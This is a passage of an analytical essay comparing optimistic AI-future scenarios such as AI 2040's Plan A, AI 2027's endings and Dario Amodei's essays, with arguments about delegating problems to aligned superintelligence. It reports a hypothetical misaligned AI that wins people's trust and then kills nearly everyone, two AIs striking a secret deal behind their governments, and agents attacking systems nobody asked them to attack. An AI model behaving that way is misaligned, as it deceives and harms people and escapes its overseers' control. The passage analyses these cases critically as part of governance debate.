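Open research means that leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. If one government dislikes what another country's laboratory is doing, the two can discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the heart of the plan, because it is how the parties decide what to regulate. The models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, stay secret. Anyone who had them could remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and terrorists might then use the model to design a biological weapon. A secret project could also use the weights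 to start its own intelligence explosion.

Wide diffusion follows largely from the openness. Once the methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders, so no small group holds the only very capable systems. AI 2040 argues that without this diffusion, even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group or one person would have sole control of an army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world.

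To keep progress reversible, governments make sure they can destroy the computing power. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side. If the deal collapses, America and Canada will move to seize the Chinese centres, and China will destroy its own chips before they can. America will likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia before China can seize them. This arrangement is called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". A country that cheats therefore loses most of its AI, and neither side has a large stock of chips left to race with.

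The economy in the scenario would feel nothing like a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the podcast interview, report that the plan limits growth to about one doubling a year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, compared with about 60% of American adults in the mid-2020s. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quoted under the announcement, puts the growth of world output in the 2030s at about 200-fold (it is printed as "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a slip). That is between seven and eight doublings in ten years, while the limit would allow ten, or roughly a thousandfold.

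In the same footnote, the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, because the population hardly grows and because of a "Citizen's Dividend". An average can rise that much while most of the money goes to a few shareholders, so how widely the gains are shared depends almost entirely on the size of the dividend and who receives it. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that governments would fund it by auctioning permits for automation capacity. The scheme requires governments to keep paying citizens whose labour they no longer need, though it does not require the AI to be generous.

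The table shows who deals with each of the four problems, and when.

| Problem | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Politicians advised by Safer-4 introduce a basic income and foreign aid in 2028 and 2029, after superintelligence | Governments pay a dividend in the 2030s, before superintelligence |
| Relations between states | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 make a secret deal in July 2028, and AIs help to overthrow China's government in 2030 | The American and Chinese governments make a verified deal in 2029, eleven years before superintelligence |
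| Misuse | The committee restricts access in 2028, and AI surveillance follows | Companies keep weights secret and governments build defences against biological weapons in the 2030s |
| Government | The committee gives up power or keeps it, probably deciding in 2028 | Existing governments stay in charge and many companies share the technology, until people hand control to AIs they trust |

### Taking away the aligned superintelligence

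*AI 2027* shows what could happen if the superintelligence is misaligned. Its race ending tells nearly the same story as its slowdown ending, but about a system that wants people out of the way. Copies of Agent-5 in government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, which the slowdown ending describes in almost the same words. Politicians become generous, diseases disappear, and America and China make peace by installing an AI called Consensus-1. For about two years, an ordinary citizen would have trouble telling which ending they were in. Then, in mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

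An AI that still needs people's cooperation can therefore produce abundance and peace without any goodwill. Its goodwill matters once it no longer needs them. Cures and a basic income in the first years after superintelligence are very weak evidence that a future will stay good, so it helps to ask of any optimistic scenario what would happen if the AI suddenly stopped needing people.

If OpenBrain had never built Safer-4, the happy ending of AI 2027 would stop in March 2028. At that point, the President is trying to win outright, and China is making vague threats of war. Workers are losing their jobs and getting little more than a few relief payments from Congress. A committee whose members nobody elected to that role controls half of the world's AI computing power. Elections continue, and both parties still have equal access to AI advice, but little else from the happy ending would remain.

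Plan A keeps far more of its benefits without superintelligence. By 2039 its world has a treaty, a dividend, competing companies and defences against engineered disease, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. These benefits depend on AI that can do nearly all human work and behaves well enough to be trusted with it. That is a weaker requirement than aligned superintelligence, since the systems are no cleverer than the best people, many groups can inspect them, and researchers have years to correct mistakes. It must still be met, and according to hardlyworking1, the authors' greatest worry is that a harmful design will get past all the safeguards.

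If someone builds a misaligned superintelligence in 2040, the dividend and the treaty will probably not save anybody. Plan A's advantage is that people can look at the evidence and wait, but AI 2040 gives a reason to doubt that they could wait forever. It prefers Plan A to a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, partly because treaties do not last, citing the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. The same reasoning applies to Plan A, so without an aligned superintelligence at the end, its good world rests on an agreement that can be expected to fail eventually.

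The plan also ends in delegation. In the epilogue, people hand over control once they are certain that their AIs are aligned. Everyone receives a share of space, much as in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, under rules that forbid slavery and torture. A critic in a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, pointed out that people may need a superintelligence to say exactly what counts as torture, so the rules already assume one with good judgement. One of the authors replied that the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the problems, and that by then "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author conceded that such competence may be very hard to produce and would not appear by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Plan A handles the urgent problems first but still leaves the most open-ended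 ones to AIs with good values.

### Is cooperation any easier to assume?

Some readers object to the delay itself. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, complained that a slowdown would hold back useful inventions when falling birth rates and weak productivity make them necessary. An economy that doubles every year partly answers this, but people would still die in the 2030s whom a superintelligence might have saved. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of the people now alive, on the extreme assumption that superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death from its first day.

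In the podcast interview, Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if the world follows the plan. About 79% of people now alive would then survive (0.85 × 0.925). Assuming a catastrophe kills everyone, racing gives them better odds only if the risk from racing is below about 21%. The authors think it is much higher than that. Someone who put it at 10% would reasonably want to go faster, at least if they counted only people now alive.

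Other critics object to the plan's open research. On the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers could publish a learning method so efficient that it makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which would make the treaty's data centre inspections useless. The commenter proposed restricting publication and requiring security clearances, as governments do for nuclear weapons. One co-author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to tougher rules if there were the political will for them. Another participant warned that if only Washington and Beijing knew the efficient method, each could run superintelligences without the other noticing. But publication is hard to undo, which is in tension with the plan's principle of reversibility.

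The data centres in Canada and Mongolia carry a similar risk. If the treaty fails and nobody destroys the chips, the race will restart with far more computing power than it had in 2029. The researcher Tom Davidson compares this to dry tinder. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that building the centres makes sense only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, inspectors can verify what the centres are doing, and the threat to destroy them is reliable. A commenter who worked on the project's publication preferred to limit the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. An author ranked that among about five plans that can compete with Plan A. In the same discussion, an author wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

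The political objection is the most damaging, because Plan A may only replace one enormous assumption with another. Buteau says its biggest assumption is that the United States and China can coordinate while distrusting each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the plan a wish list, in which America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. In *AI 2027*, the two governments consider much the same measures in December 2027 and choose to do nothing, even though both are already working on inspection technology. Plan A has a deal in 2029, although human nature has not changed in between.

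In *AI 2040*, America has a large lead in both AI and computing power, so China gains by accepting treaty limits before the gap grows. *AI 2040* predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the plan, because those who would otherwise end up in control have the most to lose. It gives less explanation of why an American government would give up a growing lead. A commenter under the announcement thought a popular president would more likely take over the AI companies, roughly as the President does in *AI 2027*, and doubted that a treaty with China could coexist with private ownership of such a technology.

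Kokotajlo gave the plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Combined with his 15% risk of catastrophe, that range implies about a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids disaster. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later interviewed him about why he had already revised his estimate of the plan's chances. Alexander relayed Kokotajlo's argument that the plan should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. Anyone who proposes a data-centre ban or a job retraining scheme, on this view, should be able to say where it leads and whether the result is better than Plan A. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further research, likewise invited people to write rival scenarios in the same detail.

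Assuming that states will cooperate is still different from assuming that a superintelligence will be aligned, because governments can sign part of an agreement, inspect a few data centres and find out within months whether the other side is cheating. The alignment team in *AI 2027* knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, the team will find out too late. A limited deal that fails may also teach the negotiators something. Kokotajlo now favours starting with regulation inside the United States, which does not require China's agreement. It would not stop DeepCent, but it could put inspections and public research in place at the leading companies and give American officials a working example to show Beijing.

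## Depictions that treat each problem separately

Plan A leaves its hardest questions to trusted AIs at the end, but some other hopeful writers try to answer each problem separately, asking how much extra intelligence would help with disease, poverty, war and work. The best-known example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei assumes that everything goes right and admits that much of the picture is guesswork.

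Amodei imagines a system close to a superintelligence that does not rule anyone. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to face obstacles that intelligence cannot quickly remove.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies the same economic reasoning to intelligence and names five things that would hold back even a very clever system:

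- *The speed of the physical world.* Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by only about 20 days.
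- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work.
- *Physical law.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs some minimum amount of energy.

The fourth limit contains the essay's largest assumption, which is that the AI is aligned. Amodei remarks in passing that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and he leaves unaligned AI to the discussion of risks, which he sets aside. The AI must also have more than intent alignment, because it respects laws that its owner might prefer to ignore. In Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, good will guides how a supreme machine uses its power, whereas in Amodei's world it leads a powerful machine to wait for regulatory approval as everyone else does.

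He expects these limits to loosen with time, except for the laws of physics. An AI might invent laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Inventing the tests is a scientific problem, but creating the jurisdictions requires a government's consent, and he does not explain how anyone would get it.

### From a molecule to a patient

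Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug for a tropical disease would normally take five years of research, seven years of trials and approval, and eight more years to reach half the patients in the poorest countries. If an AI does the research 100 times faster and the other stages take as long as before, the research takes 18 days, but reaching those patients still takes about 15 years instead of 20.

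Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The standard formula for a trial with two equal groups supports him. If a share *p* of patients recover with the drug and a share *r* without it, each group needs about 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)] ÷ (*p* − *r*)² patients to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. A drug that raises recovery from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800 patients in each group. One that raises it from 50% to 90% needs about 17, although regulators would want many more to look for side effects.

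Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If the imaginary drug works so well that its trials take one year, the total wait falls to nine years. Nearly all of that time is delivery, which the AI can also speed up by designing a better product. Malaria treatment has to reach people every time they fall ill, whereas a vaccine that works after one dose needs only one visit. If that halves the delivery time, patients wait about five years. Faster research accounts for only five of the 15 years saved.

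He estimates that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, given a huge effort by charities, companies and governments. Delivery therefore depends on people as well as on technical ability.

Amodei expects powerful AI to make major biological discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major advance a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these advances, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

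Some of his predictions go further than this reasoning allows. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Reaching 95% sooner would require better discoveries than those of recent decades.

Amodei makes a similar forecast for the mind, including cures for most depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and help with everyday troubles such as poor concentration. Capability alone might be enough to produce the drugs. He also suggests an AI coach that studies how a person behaves and helps them do better, but its value depends heavily on whose goals it pursues. In a later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that an unscrupulous leader could use an AI agent that has known someone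 for years to shape all their opinions. The coach and the manipulative agent would need much the same skills, and a user might not be able to tell them apart.

### Poverty, peace and work

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from medicine to politics. He doubts that an AI could plan the whole world economy, as Asimov's Machines do, and thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy even if it could. He prefers AI advisers that make a few good decisions, as planners did in the East Asian countries that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. In what he calls a dream scenario, such advice adds 10 percentage points to annual growth in the developing world, and the spread of new technology another 10.

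He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of $2,000 a head, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so it would take the full ten years, even before allowing for population growth. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to pass the current American level of $75,000. To do that in ten years at that rate, a country would need to start at about $12,100, and India, for example, starts below $3,000.

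Even the slower version needs governments to take the advice. Amodei lists corruption among the obstacles and wants to respect each country's right to decide for itself, so some may refuse. He also worries that individuals will reject new treatments, and thinks it wrong to force them. A Sysop would not need a government's consent. Relying on consent is one way Amodei's scenario avoids the single premise, but it makes progress slower.

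In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour peace and democracy in the way that it favours health, because hostile states can use AI too, whereas diseases cannot. AI may even help autocrats more, by making propaganda and surveillance much better.

His solution is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly and delays its rivals' access. The coalition uses its lead to gain military superiority and shares the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until even its opponents are better off giving up the competition. He calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

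A coalition that no rival can resist comes close to being a singleton with several governments at the top. The AI needs only intent alignment, because good will is supposed to come from the voters and courts of the member states. That improves on the single premise, since people can vote out a bad government more easily than they can replace a bad Sysop. But the coalition's power still produces the peace, along with much of the hoped-for spread of democracy inside other countries. That spread relies on AI services that autocrats could block if they had equally good AI.

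Amodei finds work the hardest subject to predict. He isn't very worried about people losing a sense of meaning, since they enjoy swimming or video games without being the best at them. He finds income a harder problem. As long as AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and may earn more, but he expects AI eventually to become so good and cheap that this stops working. He mentions a large basic income, which needs a government willing to pay it. He also imagines an economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems judge deserves reward, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. This second idea is very close to the premise that one aligned superintelligence solves every other problem, except that it relies on many AI systems.

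The essay ends by discussing Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a fictional society whose principles Amodei compares to his own. He uses the Culture to argue that fairness and cooperation tend to win. In the novels, however, superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything, so the society he uses as an example of human values prevailing depends on those machines being good.

### From a country of geniuses to a speed limit

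In January 2026, Amodei asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million AI geniuses suddenly appeared. He listed rogue AI, terrorism, seizures of power, economic disruption and the side effects of very fast change. Many of the benefits he had described in 2024 now had a matching danger, although he still thought the odds of overcoming these dangers were good.

He had also become more worried about his own side. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power with AI, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies. He still wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but with a ban on using it for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He feared that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A balance of power between states would not solve this,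 because each state could use its AI to repress its own people. The voters who supply the entente's good will might therefore lose control of it.

Amodei had become more doubtful that people would keep their place in the economy through comparative advantage, the principle that the less productive party still gains from trade by doing what it is relatively best at. If an AI can do a clerk's day of work for 10 cents, an employer gains at most 10 cents by hiring the clerk, and arranging the payment may cost more than that. He recommended progressive taxation, partly because extreme wealth lets a few people control government policy. He also argued that democracy depends on the economy needing the population. His fears about income now extended to government, which he had mostly treated as a separate subject in 2024.

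In the later essay, Amodei also hopes that AI will solve the remaining problems. He describes his economic measures as ways to gain time until AI can help people restructure markets. He hopes for similar help with unforeseen problems, but only from an AI that people trust not to kill them, that no oppressive government controls, and that really works on their behalf. These conditions cover misalignment, concentrated power and the difference between intent and value alignment, so much of the work has to be done before AI can provide this help.

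In the same essay he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because rivals would carry on. He supported only a slight moderation, in which democracies deny chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to take more care. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down. AI had begun to improve much faster by helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and that the public needed time to decide how to use the technology.

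In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. But he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days and delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the voluntary wait hopelessly small. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations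 to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, at the lower end of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei asserts good choices can make the risks very small but hardly argues for it. The complaint also applies to the 2024 essay, which sets alignment aside to discuss the benefits of AI. Still, Amodei's view of institutions has changed considerably. In 2024, he saw slow human institutions mainly as something that held back those benefits, and by late 2026 he was asking legislators to add a delay of their own.

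### Peace as a starting condition

Amodei at least proposes a way to reach peace. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made peace a ground rule of its 2022 contest for hopeful depictions of the year 2045. Entries had to describe a world where artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, and the world could not be a dystopia.

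The contest's rules require a balance of power, so entrants could not have a single supreme AI solve everything. They had to find another source of fair distribution and good government, which makes the contest a useful exercise. But the rules also assume a large part of the answer, because they stipulate that relations between states have gone well and that alignment has worked well enough to prevent catastrophe. Even an excellent entry is therefore weak evidence that a balance among great powers would survive the invention of general AI. In AI 2027, by contrast, the balance lasts only a few months.

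### A good ending that needs weaker AI

The European think tank Centre for Future Generations wanted to test policies against several futures, good and bad. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios, each with two endings, that differ in how fast AI improves and how many actors control it. The scenarios range from a plateau in progress to a rapid take-off driven by self-improving systems.

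The plateau scenario has the most clearly good ending, "A Bright Winter". A huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains, and investors lose interest. Free models keep prices low, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and most people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations have good defences. Nobody builds a new biological weapon with AI, partly because the models cannot simulate specific viral mutations and partly because international agreements have made laboratory supplies more secure. By 2029, AI is an ordinary tool, no superintelligence exists, and the problem of aligning one remains unsolved.

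In the other ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the same training run succeeds. A rival company releases a comparable model that anyone can download, with safeguards to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. Outside researchers break the safeguards within months, hackers attack small firms and local governments, and nobody can take the model back. Governments ban the publication of the largest models, and small companies have to buy protection from AI firms. The two worlds are identical until mid-2027, and the one with the more capable AI turns out worse because its institutions are not ready for it.

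Central control does not guarantee a better result. In the "Big AI" scenario, a few American firms keep their best systems private and AI makes daily life easier. In one ending, digital workers bring growth but labour and ethics are neglected. In the other, the firms become so powerful that even governments cannot challenge them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* concludes that openly available models help prevent concentrated power but need strong defences against misuse. Two of the four problems therefore conflict, since a policy that helps with misuse may make government worse.

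The bright winter also looks unlikely. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, progress stalls by late 2026, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it had sped up drastically since the summer. A faster world might still have the scenario's good features, but governments would have to deliberately create the time that the plateau provides.

### Where the good things come from

The table sorts the main goods in these depictions by what produces them.

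| Good | What produces it | What the depiction takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| New cures, in Amodei's 2024 essay | Ability | The AI does honest research |
| Cures for people in poor countries, in the same essay | Ability, charities and governments | People make the effort, which Amodei says is not certain |
| Peace, under the entente | The coalition's military superiority | Its members reach powerful AI first and remain democracies |
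| Peace, in the 2022 contest | No cause given | The rules require it |
| Income after most jobs have gone | Taxes, or the AIs' own judgement | Somebody finds a workable system, which Amodei leaves open |
| Cheap and fairly safe AI, in "A Bright Winter" | Competition, open models and time | AI stops improving quickly |

New cures are the only benefit that could come close to following from an AI's ability alone. Even they need some alignment, because a system that falsified its experiments would be useless however capable it was. Researchers can at least check the system's results gradually, by giving a drug to a few patients and seeing whether they recover.

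## The argument for leaving later problems to an aligned superintelligence

Amodei hopes that AI will one day help people restructure markets, and Plan A ends with people handing control to AIs they trust. Both put off hard problems until more intelligent AI can take them on. The strongest argument for doing so is the delegation argument, which MacAskill and Moorhouse present fairly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* before arguing against it. Its defenders combine the all-or-nothing view with the claim that most other problems will arise only after somebody has built a superintelligence. They conclude that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because any treaty or tax prepared beforehand would be useless if the superintelligence is misaligned and unnecessary if it is aligned.

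Someone could therefore believe that war is the worst thing in the world and still conclude that the best thing they can do this year to prevent it is alignment research.

### Where waiting is right

Suppose chemists can test 1,000 possible drugs a year, and an AI that arrives in five years can test a million in its first month. The AI would repeat the chemists' five years of work in under four hours. Hiring more chemists today would help people who fall ill during those five years, but it would add almost nothing afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late in the period of rapid change. They would still like at least a few people to become experts in them.

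Bostrom has used a related argument about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. In an interview quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he imagines people facing advanced biotechnology, then nanotechnology, then AI, each of which might kill everyone. If AI came first and people survived it, he thinks it would handle the other two. If each technology had a 10% chance of ending the world, people would have about a 73% chance of surviving all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 90% chance of surviving AI alone. Even if hurrying raised the risk from AI to 25%, developing AI first would still be slightly safer.

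This calculation holds only if superintelligence arrives all at once. A much weaker AI might help somebody make a virus, so part of the biological danger would come before the superintelligence that removes it.

Defenders can also point out that few people are able to do useful alignment research, and that a failure there may be impossible to undo. That is a good reason for those people to keep working on alignment, but a weaker reason for treaty lawyers to stop writing treaties, since most of them would probably make poor alignment researchers.

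### When help comes too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which waiting fails. The simplest is that a problem arrives before the system that could solve it. If an AI could guide a moderately skilled biologist through making a dangerous virus in 2028, and a superintelligence able to stop any epidemic arrived in 2031, people would have to rely for three years on controls over laboratory supplies, stocks of protective equipment and other preparations. AI could also distort public debate before superintelligence arrives, or help people seize power, and those people might then own the superintelligence.

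Some chances to act also close early. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. If the next lasts as long, diplomats thinking about satellites and Moon bases may write the rules under which a superintelligence's owners divide up the planets. Changing the rules later would mean persuading whoever had gained from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement to ban settlement probes from leaving the Solar System without wide approval, at least for a while. People could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space. This also delegates the problem, but governments would have to agree to the ban before the first probe left.

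Institutions can take years to build. An AI might draft a perfect treaty on inspecting data centres in a second, but legislatures would still have to ratify it, inspectors would have to learn the work, and each government would want to see a few inspections succeed before relying on them for its safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the history of the last century compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

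A defender could answer that leaders will have superintelligent advisers by then. Such advisers might help a great deal, but a leader still has to understand the advice, trust it and be allowed to ask for it. In early 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Politicians also tend to pick advisers partly for loyalty, and might ignore an AI that told them unwelcome things. Changing procurement rules and building trust now would let leaders use such help sooner, and in a very fast transition even a few months might matter.

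The remaining condition concerns who is in charge when the system arrives. Whoever wins the American presidential election of November 2028 will hold office until January 2033. If a superintelligence appears in 2031, voters will have chosen one of the people with the most influence over its early use more than two years before it could advise them. Company chiefs often stay for years too. Developers also have to settle the system's character before it can advise them. For example, they have to decide what an AI should do if it is instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. The owner of a system that simply obeys could later ask it whether it should be less obedient, but only if he wanted to know.

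How much each condition matters depends on the speed of the transition. A defender of the argument can assume that superintelligence follows human-level AI within months, as in *AI 2027*, which leaves little time for an epidemic in between but also little time to negotiate a treaty. If the transition takes 20 years, governments can build institutions with the help of steadily better AI, but they must also get through 20 years of dangerous systems.

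### Deals that nobody signs after winning

One case is an agreement that both sides would want now but one would refuse later. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "veil of ignorance" case, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The United States and China don't know which of them would win a race to superintelligence, so each could promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

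Suppose two sides are in a race whose winner takes everything, and the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning. Each side values a share *s* of the world's resources at the square root of *s*, so the first few per cent, which might feed and defend a whole country, are worth much more to it than the last few. The two sides consider a deal that gives each a fixed share equal to its chance of winning, 80% for the stronger and 20% for the weaker.

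| | Weaker side | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal (a sure 20% or 80%) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Value of racing, before the result is known | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Value of taking everything, after winning | 1 | 1 |

Before the race ends, both sides do better by signing. Once one side has won, it can keep everything, which is worth 1 to it, compared with 0.45 or 0.89 under the deal, so it has no selfish reason to sign.

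The chance to make a deal also shrinks gradually. With this way of valuing shares, a side that expects to win with probability *p* will accept any share of at least *p*². At 80%, the stronger side would give up as much as 36% of the world to avoid the gamble. At 95% it would give up about 10%, and at 99% only about 2%. Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and they can't both get it. Two equally confident rivals can agree only if each puts its own chance at about 71% or less.

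Signing an agreement is not enough, because the winner can break its promise. The stronger side would gain only 0.11 by doing so, so a fairly small penalty might deter it, but the weaker side, if it won against the odds, would gain 0.55. It is also hard to see who would punish a state that had the world's only superintelligence. The parties would have to build in enforcement beforehand, perhaps by using AI systems that both had inspected and that would refuse to help break the agreement.

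If promises can be enforced, each side gets its agreed share whoever wins, so neither gains much by racing or by skimping on safety to get ahead. But the deadline for making a deal doesn't change, because a side that has already won would decline even a perfectly enforceable contract that gave it 0.45 instead of 1.

The result depends on the square root. If a state valued shares in simple proportion, a sure 20% would be worth as much as a 20% chance of everything, and it would gain nothing by signing. A government that cared mostly about ruling the world, or about the total victory of its ideology, would prefer the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the wealth at stake could make leaders more cooperative, because a slightly larger share matters less when the total is so large. That seems likely for food and medicine, but much less clear for power, where one side's gain is often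 the other's loss.

A superintelligence with good values would share with the losers even without a treaty, as the delegation argument holds. But a government that wins a race will probably own a system that follows the government's instructions. The treaty insures against that outcome, and on these numbers both sides are better off signing it.

### Which of the four problems can wait

Each of the four problems includes questions of knowledge, such as which tax works best, and questions of commitment, such as who has to pay it. A superintelligence could answer the questions of knowledge later, and probably better than people can now. The questions of commitment are harder to postpone, because people who have become powerful enough to ignore a commitment have little reason to make one.

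Settling the ideal basic income can wait, since the economy it would apply to does not exist yet. Establishing a legal claim to some share of the wealth from AI is more urgent, because a parliament can tax AI companies more easily while they still need its country's courts, electricity and workers.

*Relations between states* can wait the least, because the deal in the table is available only while both sides are unsure of the result. It makes sense for governments to agree on the main terms early but leave some of the technical methods open, because AI may later provide much better ways to check for cheating.

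Whether defences against misuse can wait for an aligned superintelligence depends on the technology. Defences against engineered viruses cannot wait if weaker AI systems can already help attackers, but detailed defences against nanotechnology probably can, since nobody knows what the weapons would look like.

Many improvements to government, such as better ways of voting or drafting laws, can be left for later, but the question of who holds power cannot. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the state. As it becomes clearer who would be in such a group, its likely members will have more reason and more ability to resist restrictions on seizing power.

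### Accepting harm now in return for help later

Some people use the delegation argument to justify making certain problems worse, as well as neglecting them. The main example in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, is climate change. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for committing fully to AI data centres because people were never going to meet their climate goals anyway. On this view, the extra emissions are worth it because a superintelligence can then repair the climate.

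Part of the chapter's case against this is that nobody has good reason to think superintelligence is close, or even possible. That part has aged badly because it relies heavily on the failings of language models up to 2024, and progress has since sped up, as Amodei acknowledged when he called for a slower pace.

The other part of the case, which does not depend on dates, is that poverty and climate change are largely coordination problems. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time, however intelligent the machine looking for it. The chapter also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. A system free enough to find what people have missed might also choose goals that are bad for them.

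The point about cooperation is strong for some problems and weak for others. Governments must persuade companies to pay extra for clean electricity if it costs more than coal, but if a superintelligence made it much cheaper, most companies would switch without persuasion and the need for cooperation would mostly disappear. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* says that a cheap and easy fix for the climate is possible, but that there is a significant chance none will be found. No invention could remove the need for cooperation in a dispute over which of two governments should be supreme.

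Even an optimist should count only the benefit that the extra harm adds. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2032 anyway, and a rush to build gas-powered data centres brings it forward to 2031. The extra emissions then lead to one more year of the system's help. That year might still justify the damage, but advocates need to compare the damage with the value of the year multiplied by the chance that the system is aligned, finds a solution and persuades governments to adopt it. If each of those three steps has an 80% chance, all three succeed about half the time.

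### Superintelligence or stagnation

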